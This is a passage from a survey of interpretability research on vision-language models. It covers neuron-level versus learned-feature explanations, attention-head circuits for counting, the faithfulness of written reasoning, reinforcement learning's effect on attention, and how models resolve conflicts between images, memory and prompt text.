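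The evidence for interference is therefore weak, but there is little reason to expect the effects of features to add up outside an attribution graph. In a graph, they add up because the attention weights are frozen. When someone changes two features in a running model, later layers recompute their attention and normalisation, so each change can alter the effect of the other. The Mars experiment may have avoided some of these problems because its Earth features came from an actual picture of Earth, so the model normally produces them together. Strengthening two sets of features by a fixed factor can create a combination that never occurs in normal use.

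### Whether learned features are necessary

Two studies from late 2026 question the reason for training these extra networks. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and worked on the multimodal neurons paper, now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons. The neuron for cats and cars came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Cammarata now interprets it as responding to a V shape that both have in common, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

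Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, without changing its size or training data. This raised the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to concepts that grow in small steps. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

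Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the text model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These preliminary figures depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job. For the Spider-Man neuron, for example, a photograph of a spider and a drawing of a superhero could count as one concept or two. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that researchers use several definitions, such as responding to similar inputs or having a single causal role, and that the same neuron can meet one definition but not another.

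Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on two questions with little in common, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

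Neurons can also replace learned features in some practical work. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders, and they traced circuits directly through the neurons. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers. The case for sparse autoencoders also has weaknesses, since they did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark mentioned in *Methodological disaster zone*.

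Critics doubt that neurons make the larger problem much easier. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image classifier, principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons.

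The answer may depend on which part of the model one wants to explain. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among MLP neurons. If this is right, Yang and colleagues might have been able to use Gemma's own neurons instead of transcoders, but Zhou, who studied the residual stream, would still have needed an autoencoder or something similar.

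Unlike sparse features, neurons are the model's actual components, so they add no reconstruction error, but they can be much more numerous. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of activations among the expert neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit to 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to 286,000.

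Gemma-3-4B has 348,160 MLP neurons, so a share in that range would be roughly 75,000 to 132,000 neurons per token. Yang and colleagues' transcoders use at most 1,632 features per token across all 34 layers, which makes the graph much smaller. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because nobody has reported how much the transcoders raise Gemma's loss.

Cammarata tested image inputs in InceptionV1, which only classifies images. The results for Qwen3-32B come from text, as do Shone and Dunlap's results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. None of these results cover neurons that process image tokens in the decoder of a vision-language model. Those neurons might be harder to separate, because Yang and colleagues often saw many nearly identical visual features active at once in Gemma. They attribute this to the large amount of information in each image token.

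## Multi-step reasoning: counting and written chains of thought

Gemma-3-4B answered "5" for a hand with six fingers, which shows that a model can produce a number without counting. Pictures of identical black dots remove this shortcut. Nothing about a dot suggests how many others there are, so the model has to tell the dots apart and combine them into a total. *Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used such pictures to trace counting through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from the image tokens to individual attention heads.

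Che and colleagues have Qwen2.5-VL count one to ten dots on a white square. They centre each dot in its own cell of a 28-pixel grid. Each cell is the same size as the area covered by one image token, so no dot is split between tokens. The model still counts the dots correctly in only 76.1% of pictures. Its accuracy is 53.7% when coloured polygons replace the dots, and 73.5% with photorealistic cats, cars and other objects from an image generator. Most errors are small, and for dots the answer is within one of the correct number 96.2% of the time.

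The model also handles small numbers differently from large ones. In a two-dimensional plot of its internal states, pictures with one to four dots form separate clusters, while those with more dots overlap. Che and colleagues compare this to people, who recognise a few objects at a glance but estimate larger numbers. Such plots can distort distances, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

### When the count leaves the image tokens

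Visual Activation Patching applies activation patching to pairs of these pictures that have the same layout but different numbers of dots, such as three and five. Che and colleagues insert states from the model's run on the five-dot picture into its run on the three-dot picture, for one group of tokens and one layer at a time. The "overwrite rate" is the share of pairs in which the answer then changes to the other picture's count, in this example from "three" to "five".

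Che and colleagues tested 100 pairs. Replacing all the image tokens had a large effect up to about layer 15 of 28, but it fell sharply after that. The effect of replacing the last token of the prompt then grew and peaked at layer 23. They conclude that the count moves from the image tokens to the last token in layers 15 to 22.

Replacing every image token in an early layer amounts to giving the model the other picture, so the answer has to change. The layer at which the replacement stops changing the answer is informative, because by then the last token already contains the image information needed for the answer.

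Replacing the question tokens had almost no effect at any layer. This suggests that the count passes directly from the image tokens to the last token, the route Salazar and colleagues found for naming objects. But the question tokens may also have held the count, because replacing them alone leaves the original count at the image tokens, and it could have reached the last token from there.

The logit lens shows the count later than patching does. At the last token, the right number enters the top ten words between layers 19 and 26 and ranks first at layers 27 and 28. The last token therefore carries the count for several layers before the logit lens can read it as a word.

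InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B show the same handover from the image tokens to the last token. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image tokens lose their effect but the last token doesn't gain it. Che and colleagues suggest that LLaVA never developed the necessary components in training. LLaVA counts only 24% of the dot pictures correctly, so there is little successful counting to trace.

### A running count

Patching all the image tokens together can't show whether they already contain a count or only the individual dots, which later layers might count. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) studied this in the same model with CountScope, a tool they built because the logit lens was too noisy for numbers. CountScope inserts the model's internal state for one item into a separate prompt, which contains a single placeholder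 item and asks how many items there are. The model's answer indicates the count stored in the inserted state.

In pictures of five identical shapes, the first shape gives "one" with probability 0.51, the second gives "two" with 0.63, and the third gives "three" with 0.71. The shapes are numbered in the order their image tokens appear in the sequence. The pattern is less clean after that, since the fourth shape gives "five" more often than "four". The running count is much clearer in text, where every item in a list of nine gives its own position with probability at least 0.84.

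Hasani and colleagues then tested whether the model adds to the previous count or starts again from all the items. They took the model's states for the last two objects in one picture and inserted them at the first two objects in another. If the pictures have four and five objects, a model that continues from the last count should reach 4 + 5 − 2 = 7. The answers shifted towards this prediction. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete switch), the average shift was about 0.4 for pictures and between 0.16 and 0.9 for text, depending on whether the question came before or after the list.

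In larger images, background tokens gave the right total with a probability of about 0.6, compared with 0.42 to 0.46 for object tokens. This complicates the idea of a counter that moves from object to object. The image encoder lets every patch exchange information with every other, so information about the total could end up almost anywhere.

CountScope also shows that the numbers one to nine become readable between about layers 5 and 16, with larger numbers appearing in deeper layers. This fits with Che and colleagues' result. The count seems to form at the image tokens by about layer 16, move to the last token over the next several layers, and turn into a word near the end.

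### Why a probe can count dots

Che and colleagues object to probing studies that use pictures this simple. They report that a linear probe can count with over 99% accuracy before the decoder processes the picture. A dot with a radius of 4 pixels covers about 50 pixels, so the probe can tell three dots (about 150 pixels) from five (about 250) just by adding up brightness.

The objection matters for *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, which had models count stones on computer-generated Go boards. The models failed on quantities outside the training range, but linear probes could still separate those quantities in the visual representations, so the paper concludes that perception isn't the cause of the failure. However, the probes may have relied only on the total area of the stones. If so, the representations contained enough information to separate the quantities,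 but the probe results don't show that any part of the model had computed a number.

Che and colleagues raise the same objection to CountScope, but it is less convincing there because CountScope doesn't train a classifier. The model itself produces the number after an intervention on its internal states.

### Reading single heads with HeadLens

To find the heads involved in counting, Che and colleagues patched one head's output at a time. They call a head important if this changes the logit difference by more than 0.05, and 43 of the model's 784 heads meet this threshold. The exact number is uncertain because the last of the 20 highest-scoring heads they list scores 0.054, so the other 23 would all have to fall between 0.05 and 0.054. The list's caption refers to ablation instead of patching, which may explain the mismatch.

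HeadLens then translates what a head adds to the residual stream into words:

p = softmax(U T(h W) + c)

Here h is the head's output, a vector of 128 numbers, and W is the part of the layer's output matrix that belongs to this head. Their product is the vector the head adds to the residual stream. T is a "translator" that converts vectors from this layer into the form the last layer uses, U is the unembedding matrix, and c is a constant. The result p gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

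For HeadLens, Che and colleagues train one translator per layer to predict the model's final output from the combined output of all the layer's heads, then apply it to each head separately. An older tool, AttentionLens, instead trains a separate probe for each head to predict the final answer from whatever that head contains, so most heads in the later layers appear to take part. On pictures of polygons, the top word for a head matched the model's answer 40.5% of the time on average with AttentionLens and 15.7% with HeadLens. Both tools single out the same three heads in layer 26, which are also the three most important in the list.

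Some of the numbers HeadLens returns could come from its translator rather than from the heads. The translator adds the same constant to every head's vector, and Che and colleagues trained it on pictures for which the answer is always a number. This effect can't explain differences between heads in the same layer, because they share a translator.

From the attention patterns and the decoded words, Che and colleagues distinguish four roles:

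- **Visual grounding heads**, mostly in layer 1, attend to the objects and decode to words for colours and shapes.
- **Cross-modal routing heads**, mostly in layers 18 to 24, attend to the image and turn what they read into a number. Head 23 in layer 19 puts 54% of its attention on the image, and its top word in one example is the Chinese for "three".
- **Counting aggregation heads**, in late layers, collect the number from what earlier heads have written. Head 26 in layer 26 puts only 3% of its attention on the image, but its top word is the right number 55% of the time.
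- **Awareness heads** are two late heads. One decodes to "1" whenever there is any object at all. The other decodes to "unnecessary" for a single dot, and for larger numbers mixes in Chinese words for "difficult" and "impossible".

These four groups don't divide up the 43 important heads. None of the 20 highest-scoring heads is in layer 1, so the evidence that the grounding heads matter for counting is weak. The definition of a routing head also changes between the main text, where such heads decode to numbers, and the appendix, where they do not directly encode numerical information. The claim that a head estimates difficulty is based on a handful of decoded words and is the most speculative.

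Patching shows that some of these heads affect the count, but it doesn't show that they pass the count from one to the next, as their roles imply. Path patching could test this, for example by changing only what the routing heads send to the aggregation heads. Che and colleagues consider it infeasible to isolate a complete circuit, and they didn't measure faithfulness. Their "counting circuit" is therefore a set of important heads, and nobody knows how well those heads would count on their own.

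### Whether better counting confirms the circuit

Che and colleagues also used their findings to improve the models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 8,000 pictures of dots and polygons. They added a training objective that pushes attention towards the objects, and applied it in the layers with the most grounding and routing heads. After training, they sharpened the attention of the routing and aggregation heads. The table shows accuracy in percent as they add each part. The last column averages MMMU, RealWorldQA and MathVista, which test general visual reasoning.

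| Version | Photorealistic objects | PixMo-Count | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.5 | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 79.8 | 61.7 | 59.1 |
| + attention objective | 82.3 | 63.3 | 59.5 |
| + sharper heads | 84.8 | 64.2 | 59.6 |

The full method raised accuracy by an average of 8.36 percentage points on the two counting tests and 1.54 points on the general tests. Qwen3-VL-8B, trained only on one to ten objects, improved from 35.0% to 48.2% on pictures with 11 to 20 dots.

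Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusted the attention in every layer and didn't depend on the circuit, accounts for about 55% of the gain in counting and two thirds of the gain on the general tests. The rest is better evidence for the circuit's role, since it comes from changes to layers and heads that the analysis had picked out. But the photorealistic test has only about 180 images, so its entire gain is about 20 answers. To tie the gain to these particular heads, one would also have to sharpen the same number of randomly chosen heads and find a smaller improvement.

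With the importance scores listed, the sharpening formula would spread out the attention of every head. It multiplies a head's attention scores by 1.2 times the head's importance, and a multiplier above 1 sharpens attention while one below 1 spreads it out. The highest importance listed is 0.801, which gives a multiplier of only 0.96. Che and colleagues presumably rescaled the importance scores before applying the formula.

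They tested whether any visual training would have helped as much. Training on the colours and shapes of single polygons raised shape recognition from 78.1% to 99.8% but lowered scores on the general tests by 0.3 points. Something about the counting training therefore transfers, perhaps the counting itself or perhaps just practice with pictures that contain several objects.

Che and colleagues attribute the transfer to shared heads. They used mean ablation to find the 20 most important heads for each of several tasks, and report that counting has an overlap of more than a third with the tasks that need reasoning. They measure raw overlap the same way as Nikankin and colleagues, so a third means 10 shared heads out of 20. Recognising colours shares very few. The overlap makes their explanation plausible, but they haven't shown that training changed the shared heads or that this change caused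 the gains.

### Keeping a colour with the right object

Pictures with different kinds of objects add another step. A red cube and a blue ball have the same colours and shapes as a blue cube and a red ball, so the model has to track which colour belongs to which object. This is called the binding problem.

Using CountScope, Hasani and colleagues found that the model seems to keep a separate count for each type of object. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four peaches, the count at the last peach is four, not nine. If more apples follow after a long gap, their count starts again from one, but a single different item in between doesn't reset it. They also found separate counts by type in pictures.

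Che and colleagues trained a probe to judge whether two image tokens belong to the same object. It multiplies both vectors by a learned matrix W and takes their dot product:

score = (W xᵢ) · (W xⱼ)

The probe's performance rises through the early and middle layers and falls in the late ones. A second probe, which predicts the number of objects, improves mainly between layers 15 and 23. It uses the average of the objects' tokens, which removes the total area that makes dots so easy to count. Che and colleagues conclude that the model first separates the objects and then computes their number. However, the first probe could succeed simply by detecting which tokens are close together, because neighbouring tokens often belong to the same object.

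The explanation with the most causal support is that location binds properties. The image tokens that cover the cube hold both its shape and its colour, so the model only has to find the right tokens and read the colour there. Neo and colleagues' replacement experiment showed that information about an object is mostly in its own tokens. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the question tokens may help find the object. One test would be to swap whatever marks the positions of the cube and the ball, leave their colours in place, and check whether the model gives the ball's colour when asked for the cube's.

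### What written steps add

Models can also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can compute for longer than a single pass through its layers allows. This ought to help with counting if, as Hasani and colleagues found, large numbers need more layers.

On pictures with 10 to 20 objects, written reasoning raised accuracy only from 10.0% to 15.3%. Drawing lines that divided the picture into four parts raised it to 50.4%, even though the model had to answer with just a number. According to CountScope, the image tokens in the last three parts held the right count with an average probability of 0.37, up from 0.18 without the lines. Hasani and colleagues think the lines let the model restart its count in each part, where the numbers are small.

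The order of the tokens helps explain the difference. The lines change what the image tokens contain. Written steps come after the image tokens, so they cannot alter that content and can only help the model use it better.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Making better use of the image tokens could still help a lot, because models leave some of the evidence in them unused, a problem Liu et al. call "seeing but not believing". *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, reduces this problem.

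The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B in four simulated environments. In FrozenLake, for example, the model sees a small map from above and must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Training raised its success rate from 15.6% to 78.1%. To test seeing separately from planning, they also asked the model questions about still images, such as how many holes a map contains. Accuracy on these questions rose by up to about 11 percentage points across the environments, although the model had trained only on the tasks. Training it to imitate 2,400 expert solutions per environment brought no such improvement.

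Probe results suggest that the gain came from the decoder rather than the image encoder. For the holes in FrozenLake, a probe on the image encoder scored between 65.6% and 68.9% throughout training, while a probe on layer 17 of the decoder improved from 80.6% to 91.7%. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the encoder probe scored between 20.7% and 23.6%, while the layer 17 probe improved from 47.9% to 63.6%.

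Before training, the model counted the holes correctly 28.9% of the time, far less often than the probe on layer 17. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples of this exact question. Still, the decoder evidently contained much of the necessary information, and the model didn't use it.

The paper's title is accurate only if perception ends at the encoder. Even before training, the probes performed better on the decoder than on the encoder, so the decoder does some of the visual processing. Reinforcement learning made the decoder's representations more informative, and in that sense the model did learn to perceive better.

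Zhang, Liao and colleagues trace part of the improvement to attention. During training, the average attention that an image token receives, divided by the average for all tokens (a measure from Liu et al.), rose from 0.340 to 0.358. To test whether such a shift matters, they added a positive constant λ to the attention scores of image tokens in the original model, where attention knockout would add −∞. The table shows accuracy in percent on the questions about still images, with the constant added in the second half of the decoder.

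| Tokens with extra attention | FrozenLake | EzPoints (cards) | Sokoban | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 82.2 | 25.0 | 78.8 |
| Image | 33.9 | 83.3 | 27.9 | 80.5 |
| Text | 23.3 | 77.8 | 24.3 | 78.8 |

More attention to the image helped in all four environments, while more attention to the text helped in none. The gains are small. The FrozenLake percentages are consistent with a test set of 180 images, in which a difference of 5 percentage points would be nine answers.

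It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning works in the same way. When the researchers trained λ, the attention measure for Sokoban rose from 0.411 to 0.632, a far larger shift than the 0.018 from reinforcement learning. Such a large shift can show that extra attention to the image helps, but not that a shift of 0.018 explains the improvement from reinforcement learning.

### Heads that return to the image

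A model that writes a long answer may need the image at some steps and not at others. Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, looked for moments when attention to the image suddenly rises, which they call visual revisits. For each word the model writes, they compare the share of attention on the image, a, with its average over the previous 16 words, b:

revisit = max(0, a − b) / b

If the recent average is 0.10 and the share jumps to 0.16, the value is 0.6. The shares are averages over all heads in the middle third of the decoder.

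The experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Blocking attention to the image at the highest peaks lowered accuracy on HallusionBench, a test of visual errors, by an average of 4.8 percentage points, while blocking it at random other positions lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Some difference is expected, because a peak is by definition a place where the model takes in more of the image. The reverse experiment is more convincing. In answers that had gone wrong, boosting attention to the image where the model would have been expected to revisit it raised accuracy by 2.9 points, while boosting it at random positions lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

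Kang and colleagues report that removing the ten most important heads causes most of the drop in accuracy that comes from blocking attention to the image. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the most important is head 7 in layer 14, and removing it lowers accuracy by 1.8 points. None of the ten is among Che and colleagues' 20 most important heads for counting dots, so returning to the image and reading a count may depend on different heads.

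However, the details of the head analysis are inconsistent. The top ten heads' share of the revisit signal is over 40% in one passage, at least 53% in another, and 34% before training and 54% after it in a third. The appendix also describes Qwen2.5-VL-7B as having 32 layers, although its decoder has 28. The location of these heads is therefore less certain than the effect of blocking and boosting attention.

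Kang and colleagues use the revisits to improve reinforcement learning. They build on GRPO, a standard method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO gives every word in an answer the same credit, whether or not it depended on the image. RECAP instead passes the final reward back through the answer and shrinks it at each word, but less at revisits. Suppose the reward is 1 and the usual factor is 0.9. After ten words, about 0.35 remains. About 0.46 remains if three of those words are revisits with a factor of 0.99, so the words before them get more credit.

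On HallusionBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 60.1% before reinforcement learning, 62.8% after GRPO and 66.6% after RECAP. The 72-billion-parameter version, much larger than most models in this research, scored 69.8% with GRPO and 72.9% with RECAP.

### Whether the written steps reflect the computation

The revisits are evidence that the written steps take part in the computation. Cutting off the image at a few later words makes a difference, which it would not if the answer were fixed before the model began to write. The peaks also coincide 54.7% of the time with steps that people had marked as decisions, compared with 17.4% by chance.

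But the loss of 4.8 points is small, so most answers didn't depend on those particular instances of attention to the image. And an increase in attention shows only that the model drew information from the image while generating a step. The step could still misstate that information or leave out what determined the answer.

Human ratings also can't show whether the written reasoning produced the answer. Ten annotators compared written reasoning from three versions of a model and judged RECAP's the best grounded in the image 62.1% of the time, but they could only check whether the text matched the image. A more direct test would be to change one written step, for example from "two bananas on the left" to "three", and see whether the final answer changes.

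A model's final answer sometimes contradicts its written steps. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) examined 132 cases in which models, nearly all of them small and fast, made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of these, the model worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer, which it can't simply have copied from the written steps. The written reasoning is part of the computation at least some of the time, but it isn't a reliable record of it.

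### Perception in the strongest models

Kelly and colleagues' test also measures how much the problem persists in the best commercial models, whose internals outside researchers can't inspect. Its 544 questions, 316 of them with images, are easy for people and come in groups of four similar ones. A model passes a group only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four tries. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of 18 models, gets 97.8% of individual answers right and passes 92.4% of the groups.

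Visual perception errors account for 73% of wrong answers. The two largest categories are misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). In 173 of 303 counting errors, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, much like Qwen2.5-VL's errors with dots. Another AI model classified the errors. A second classifier model chose the same cause in 84% of cases and attributed 72% of the wrong answers to perception.

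More reasoning helps far less with images than with text. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort reduced the share of groups it passed from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in vision. People, by contrast, were most accurate on the visual questions.

The test overstates how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. It also can't show whether the encoder misses a detail or the decoder fails to use it. Extra reasoning helped only a little, which fits either explanation, because more text can't restore a detail that the encoder lost, and the model may keep ignoring a detail that the encoder captured. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle, missing the detail that had changed.

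## When the image contradicts memory or text

A model can make errors, such as accepting a false premise, when the image conflicts with another source. Researchers create such conflicts on purpose because the model's answer indicates which source it followed.

Some experiments use an image that contradicts a fact the model learned in training, such as a picture of a blue strawberry. In others, the image contradicts text in the prompt, such as a photograph of a blue sky next to a passage about a grey one. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) also studies conflicts between memory and text, which don't depend on what the image shows.

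### Building a conflict

*Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues) introduced Visual CounterFact, a set of realistic pictures that contradict common knowledge about the colour or size of familiar objects. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues) introduced WHOOPS-AHA!, which combines pictures that violate common sense, such as a snowman in the desert, with prompts that lead to a specific next word.

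A strange picture creates a conflict only if the model has learned what is normal. *Believing Is Seeing* therefore first tested each question without an image, and kept the question only if the model favoured the remembered answer. Between 391 and 425 of the 500 WHOOPS-AHA! items passed this test, depending on the model.

### One picture, two questions

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* shows a model a recoloured object and asks two questions about it. For a blue strawberry, the right answer to "What color is this strawberry here?" is blue, and to "What color is a strawberry usually?" it is red. The study covers Qwen2.5-VL (3B and 7B), LLaVA-NeXT-7B, and PaliGemma (3B and 10B).

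All five models answered the "here" question correctly for at least 86% of the recoloured pictures. They did worse on the "usually" question because they tended to name the colour in the picture. Accuracy on that question ranged from 17.7% for the smaller Qwen model to 55.7% for the larger one, compared with more than 90% for all five models with normal pictures.

The researchers kept only pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, which left 73 to 212 of 467. They then inserted the last token's state from the run on one question into the run on the other, in both directions. Eighty percent of the effect built up within 7 to 16 layers, starting at 52% to 76% of the decoder's depth. States from the "here" run changed half of the "usually" answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than states from the "usually" run changed half of the "here" answers.

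Next, they patched each attention head separately and gave it one score per direction. They used principal component analysis to find the main axis along which the heads' scores vary, and selected heads more than two standard deviations out. "Promoting" heads push the answer towards that of the run they were patched from, and "suppressing" heads push it away. The two types make up 2.5% to 4.8% of a model's heads, mostly in the second half of the decoder.

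Setting all the promoting heads to zero at the last token changed between 68% and 96% of the "usually" answers, but only between 0.8% and 7.5% of the "here" answers. Removing the suppressing heads changed at most 19.2% of the "usually" answers.

A few late promoting heads seem to write the answer. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the difference between such a head's outputs on the two questions, the picture's colour was among the top 20 words in over 80% of examples. Most of the other selected heads, which the paper calls routing heads, almost never gave the colour. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the selected heads put 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention on the image for the "here" question. In PaliGemma, their attention hardly changed, so the two questions must have changed the content they read.

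### Whether vision is the default

The researchers conclude that a model answers from the image by default, and that answering from memory requires extra computation by the promoting heads. Their evidence is the ablations and the order in which the patches take effect.

The order of the patches is weak evidence of when the colour reaches the last token. Both runs use the same picture, so the strawberry's actual colour is available in both. An early state from the "here" run may carry only the request to report what is in the picture, and later heads may then retrieve "blue". In that case, the patch would work early even though the colour reached the last token late.

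An answer can also change sooner because its score was only slightly higher than the alternative's. Suppose the score for "red" minus the score for "blue" is +1 in the "usually" run and −5 in the "here" run. If patches in both directions close the gap between the runs at the same rate, the "usually" answer changes once a sixth of the gap is closed, and the "here" answer changes at five sixths. This can't be the whole explanation, because the restored share of the logit difference, which adjusts for the size of the gap, also rises earlier for states from the "here" run.

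The logit lens gives the opposite order. *Pixels Versus Priors* reports that predictions first reflect memory and shift to the image in the middle to late layers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested ten models and found that the image's colour overtook the remembered one at 36% to 71% of the decoder's depth, on average. The early lead for a remembered colour, such as "yellow", might come only from the word "banana" in the question. The order in which the two answers appear doesn't show which one takes more computation.

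The ablations are stronger evidence, because they show that the "usually" answers depend on the promoting heads. But the researchers found these heads by changing the question, so the heads may carry the instruction to ignore the picture rather than the remembered colour. Removing the heads and asking the "usually" question with a blank picture could test this. If the heads retrieve the memory, the model should fail, but if they only carry the instruction, it should still answer "red".

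The researchers also repeated the search, keeping the question fixed and changing the picture's colour. The table shows the share of answers that changed when they removed the promoting heads found by each search, with "usually" answers first and "here" answers second.

| Model | Heads found by changing the question | Heads found by changing the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9% / 1.4% | 1.4% / 40.6% |
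| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4% / 2.4% | 0.5% / 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0% / 7.5% | 3.8% / 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9% / 0.8% | 35.7% / 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7% / 1.7% | 25.7% / 1.8% |

The paper concludes that answers from the image are more robust because the highest figure for "here" answers in the last column is 40.6%, while the figures for "usually" answers in the middle column range from 68% to 96%. This is true of these two searches, but in the Qwen and LLaVA models, the heads from the second search matter more for "here" answers than for "usually" answers. Answers from the image therefore also depend on particular heads, and the search partly determines which heads look important.

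*Believing Is Seeing* provides further evidence of this from 11 models. Its experiments targeted the 20 heads that write most strongly towards the image's answer. Replacing their outputs with averages reversed between 1.8% and 25.2% of the answers that had followed the image, while removing random heads from the same layers reversed at most 6.5%. The models use the same route when the image agrees with memory. Most answers did not change under ablation, however, so other components can also supply the image's answer.

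Models may also be unusually likely to favour the image when the question is about colour. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) showed six models 3,049 pictures that contradict common knowledge and told them either to consider only the image or to ignore it. The models relied more on the image for colour and size, but more on memory for counts, weights, and places or times. Overall, they favoured the remembered answer in 68.9% of cases when told to ignore the image, but the image's answer in only 45.7% when told to use it. If the models generally defaulted to the image, the second figure should have been higher than the first.

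The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that these models depend on a small set of heads to name an object's usual colour when the picture shows it in another colour, and that without those heads they mostly name the colour in the picture.

### Images against statements in the prompt

When the image contradicts text, models differ widely in which one they follow. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* (ICML 2026) introduced CLEVR-CONFLICT, a controlled set of images and contradictory statements with known correct answers. LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image 9.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL 80.7%.

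With the logit lens, the researchers found that LLaVA settles on an answer in the middle of the network, while Qwen's answer flips sharply in late layers. Replacing MLP outputs in these layers reversed 73.3% of Qwen's answers that had followed the text and 23.4% of LLaVA's, but the two models had very different shares of such answers. If every answer that didn't follow the image followed the text, the intervention changed about 14% of all of Qwen's answers and 21% of LLaVA's. The researchers conclude that the MLP layers amplify remembered associations only when conflicting text has activated them, and can't override the image without such text.

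*Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs* (2025) tested 20 models and also found Qwen2.5-VL unusual. Most of the models favoured text, but Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 did not. However, a model may follow the text simply because the text is more convincing than the image.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated the strength of the evidence from the weight a model gives it. They gave four models 2,765 questions with conflicting passages and images, blurred the images and replaced words in the passages. They predict the model's preference from this formula:

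s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π

Here s is the log-odds of the text's answer over the image's answer, and π is the log-odds when the model gets only the question. The terms e_T and e_V measure how far the passage and the image, each on its own, shift the log-odds from π. The weights β_T and β_V are the same for all examples in a dataset. Suppose π = 0, e_T = 4 and e_V = −2. If β_T = 0.6 and β_V = 0.9, then s = 2.4 − 1.8 = 0.6, so the model follows the text even though it gives images more weight.

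Barua and colleagues fitted the formula's weights on examples where at most one source was degraded, then tested them on new examples where both were. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variance in preferences for three models and 69% for Gemma-3-4B. A rule that always follows the more confident source explained only 45% to 61%, so these models seem to combine the sources rather than choose one. The formula describes the models' behaviour but doesn't identify the components that combine the sources.

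### False premises and false statements

A question can also contain a false claim, for example by asking about an object that isn't in the picture. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The rate at which the models accepted the false premise ranged from 28.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 86.4% for LLaVA-7B.

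The researchers took each head's output from a run on a neutral version of the question and inserted it into the run with the false premise. This separated heads that drive the error from heads that resist it. The driving heads had about 1.5 times the total effect of the resisting heads, but their effect was spread more widely. The five strongest heads in each group accounted for 14.0% of the driving effect and 27.2% of the resisting effect. Removing the driving heads reduced errors, removing the resisting heads increased them, and removing random heads made little difference.

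In this type of conflict, the heads that support the image are the more concentrated group. This is hard to reconcile with a general account in which the image needs no special support, although here the image competes with the prompt instead of memory.

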